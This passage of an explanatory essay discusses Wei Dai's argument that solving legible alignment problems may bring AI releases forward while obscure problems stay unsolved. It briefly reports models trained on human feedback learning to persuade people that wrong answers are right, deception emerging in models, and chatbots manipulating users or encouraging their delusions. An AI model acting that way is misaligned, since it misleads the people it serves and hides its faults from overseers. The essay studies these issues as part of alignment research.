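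Solving a legible problem can also help researchers solve an obscure one. Paul Christiano has used this idea to defend his work on human feedback, the training method behind ChatGPT. In Dai's restatement, researchers need to learn how to align current models before they can align much more capable ones, so the work is worth doing even if it helps companies release products. Dai questions how far aligning the more capable models depends on aligning current ones. He would also ask Christiano whether some even less legible problem would be safer and more valuable to work on.

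In the example with dates, this defence implies that solving the legible problem earlier brings the dangerous period forward without changing its length. Suppose that researchers need five years to solve the obscure problem after they have solved the legible one. If they solve the legible problem in year 10, the leaders release the system at once and the obscure problem stays open until year 15. If they solve it in year 7, the leaders release the system that year and the obscure problem stays open until year 12.

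Faster work on the legible problem therefore neither lengthens nor shortens the dangerous period. To shorten it, the work would have to make the obscure problem easier to solve or convince leaders that the obscure problem exists. Leaders who were convinced would wait for both solutions, and solving the legible problem in year 7 would then let them release a safe system in year 12 instead of year 15.

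### Problems that become obvious and problems left to AI

Dai was surprised that nobody seemed to have written the argument down before. One commenter said that Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, had made the core of the argument in a 2023 talk about how he chooses what to work on. In Dai's terms, Shlegeris looks for problems that he can see but AI companies can't yet, and that they will probably see by the time they are about to release a transformative system. The commenter admitted that this reading involved a lot of interpretation.

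If this reading is right, researchers like Shlegeris mostly agree with Dai that neglected problems deserve attention, but disagree about what leaders understand now and will understand later. Dai thinks leaders will fail to notice some important philosophical problems. Many experimental researchers expect stronger AI to make its dangers obvious, as ChatGPT did, so they see less need to persuade anyone. They would rather have solutions ready when companies start looking for them.

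This is reassuring only if a problem becomes obvious before the release. If the obscure problem in the first example became obvious in year 8, leaders who planned to release the system in year 10 would see it in time and wait until year 12. But if researchers had solved the legible problem in year 7, the leaders would already have released the system. Deception will probably show up in models before they are extremely powerful, but it may not become clear whether control of distant space colonies corrupts people until somebody has it.

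Another commenter argued that the best time to work on a problem may be when it has just become obvious, because researchers can then run experiments on real systems. Dai compares problems that are equally tractable, but problems often become more tractable as they become more legible. The extra progress might then be worth an earlier release.

People might also be able to leave some obscure problems until AI systems can solve them. One objection to Dai is that people could postpone most of the philosophical questions if they built a corrigible system, meaning one that lets people correct it or switch it off. Dai replies that people's moral views may be dangerous too. He thinks competition for status often makes people exaggerate arbitrary parts of their values. A corrigible system would follow whoever controls it, including someone whose values had gone wrong in this way.

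The objector proposed giving the questions to groups of carefully selected philosophers who would be protected from public pressure. To keep them honest, someone would choose one of 20 groups at random and act on its conclusions only after 30 years. Another participant replied that this just moves the alignment problem from the AI system to whatever institution controls it.

Leaving philosophy to AI also assumes that AI systems will be good at it. In a reply to *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, one reader asks whether developers can make a system better at philosophy without making it more capable in general. This may be hard, because philosophers need to reason precisely and notice when they are confused, skills that are useful for almost everything else.

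### Wentworth's different worry

John Wentworth broadly agrees with Dai's conclusion but worries less about release dates. He thinks progress on legible problems often makes the illegible ones worse, and his main example is training on human feedback. A model trained this way may learn to satisfy its judges without being honest, as in the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Its visible faults then disappear, and the remaining ones are harder to find. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that this kind of training could make language models better at persuading people that wrong answers were right, without making the models better at the task.

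If Wentworth is right, solving a legible problem can do harm even when it doesn't change the release date. In the example, it might delay the solution of the obscure problem from year 12 to year 14. But his worry applies only to methods that hide faults. It gives no reason to avoid improving computer security, for instance, whereas Dai's argument might.

Wentworth was suspicious of Dai's reasoning because it implies that people should not make a good change in case others respond badly. Dai replied that the usual case against making AI more capable has the same form, since a more capable system does harm only if somebody releases it too early or fails to secure it. Wentworth saw a difference, because people who make AI more capable are directly building something dangerous. Dai asked about theoretical advances that help others build it, and the exchange ended there.

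### Dai's own attempts to explain obscure problems

If explaining obscure problems is the most valuable work, it matters how often the explanations succeed. Dai describes much of his writing as an attempt to explain such problems, and has listed about 25 of them. They range from the foundations of probability theory to how negotiators should bargain when they are unsure of a mathematical fact.

Dai says that some of the problems have become more legible, perhaps partly because of him, and that others remain largely illegible to many important groups, but he does not say how many are in each category. He writes that seeing all the problems in one place left him with "some hopelessness" about ever explaining them to everyone who matters.

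At least two problems on the list have become clearer to a wider public. One is that AI systems can manipulate people, which became easier to see when newspapers reported that chatbots had encouraged users' delusions. The other is the difficulty of winning an AI race while being careful, which Altman presumably had in mind when he considered asking rivals to pause together. Events probably did more than essays to make both problems clear, although Dai's writing may have helped some people understand those events.

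In another entry, Dai argues that AI could go wrong in many separate ways, so a short pause may do surprisingly little good compared with a long one. OpenAI used its 11-day pause in September to fix one security gap. That would not have been enough time to find and fix many problems of other kinds.

Dai ends the list with a possible shortcut, which came out of a discussion with another forum member. Researchers could try to convince leaders that there are probably important problems they do not understand, instead of explaining each one. If so, releasing a system just because the known problems looked solved would be very risky. One general point may be easier to explain than 25 specific ones, but it gives leaders no way to tell when they have waited long enough, and a company with competitors may not wait long without one.
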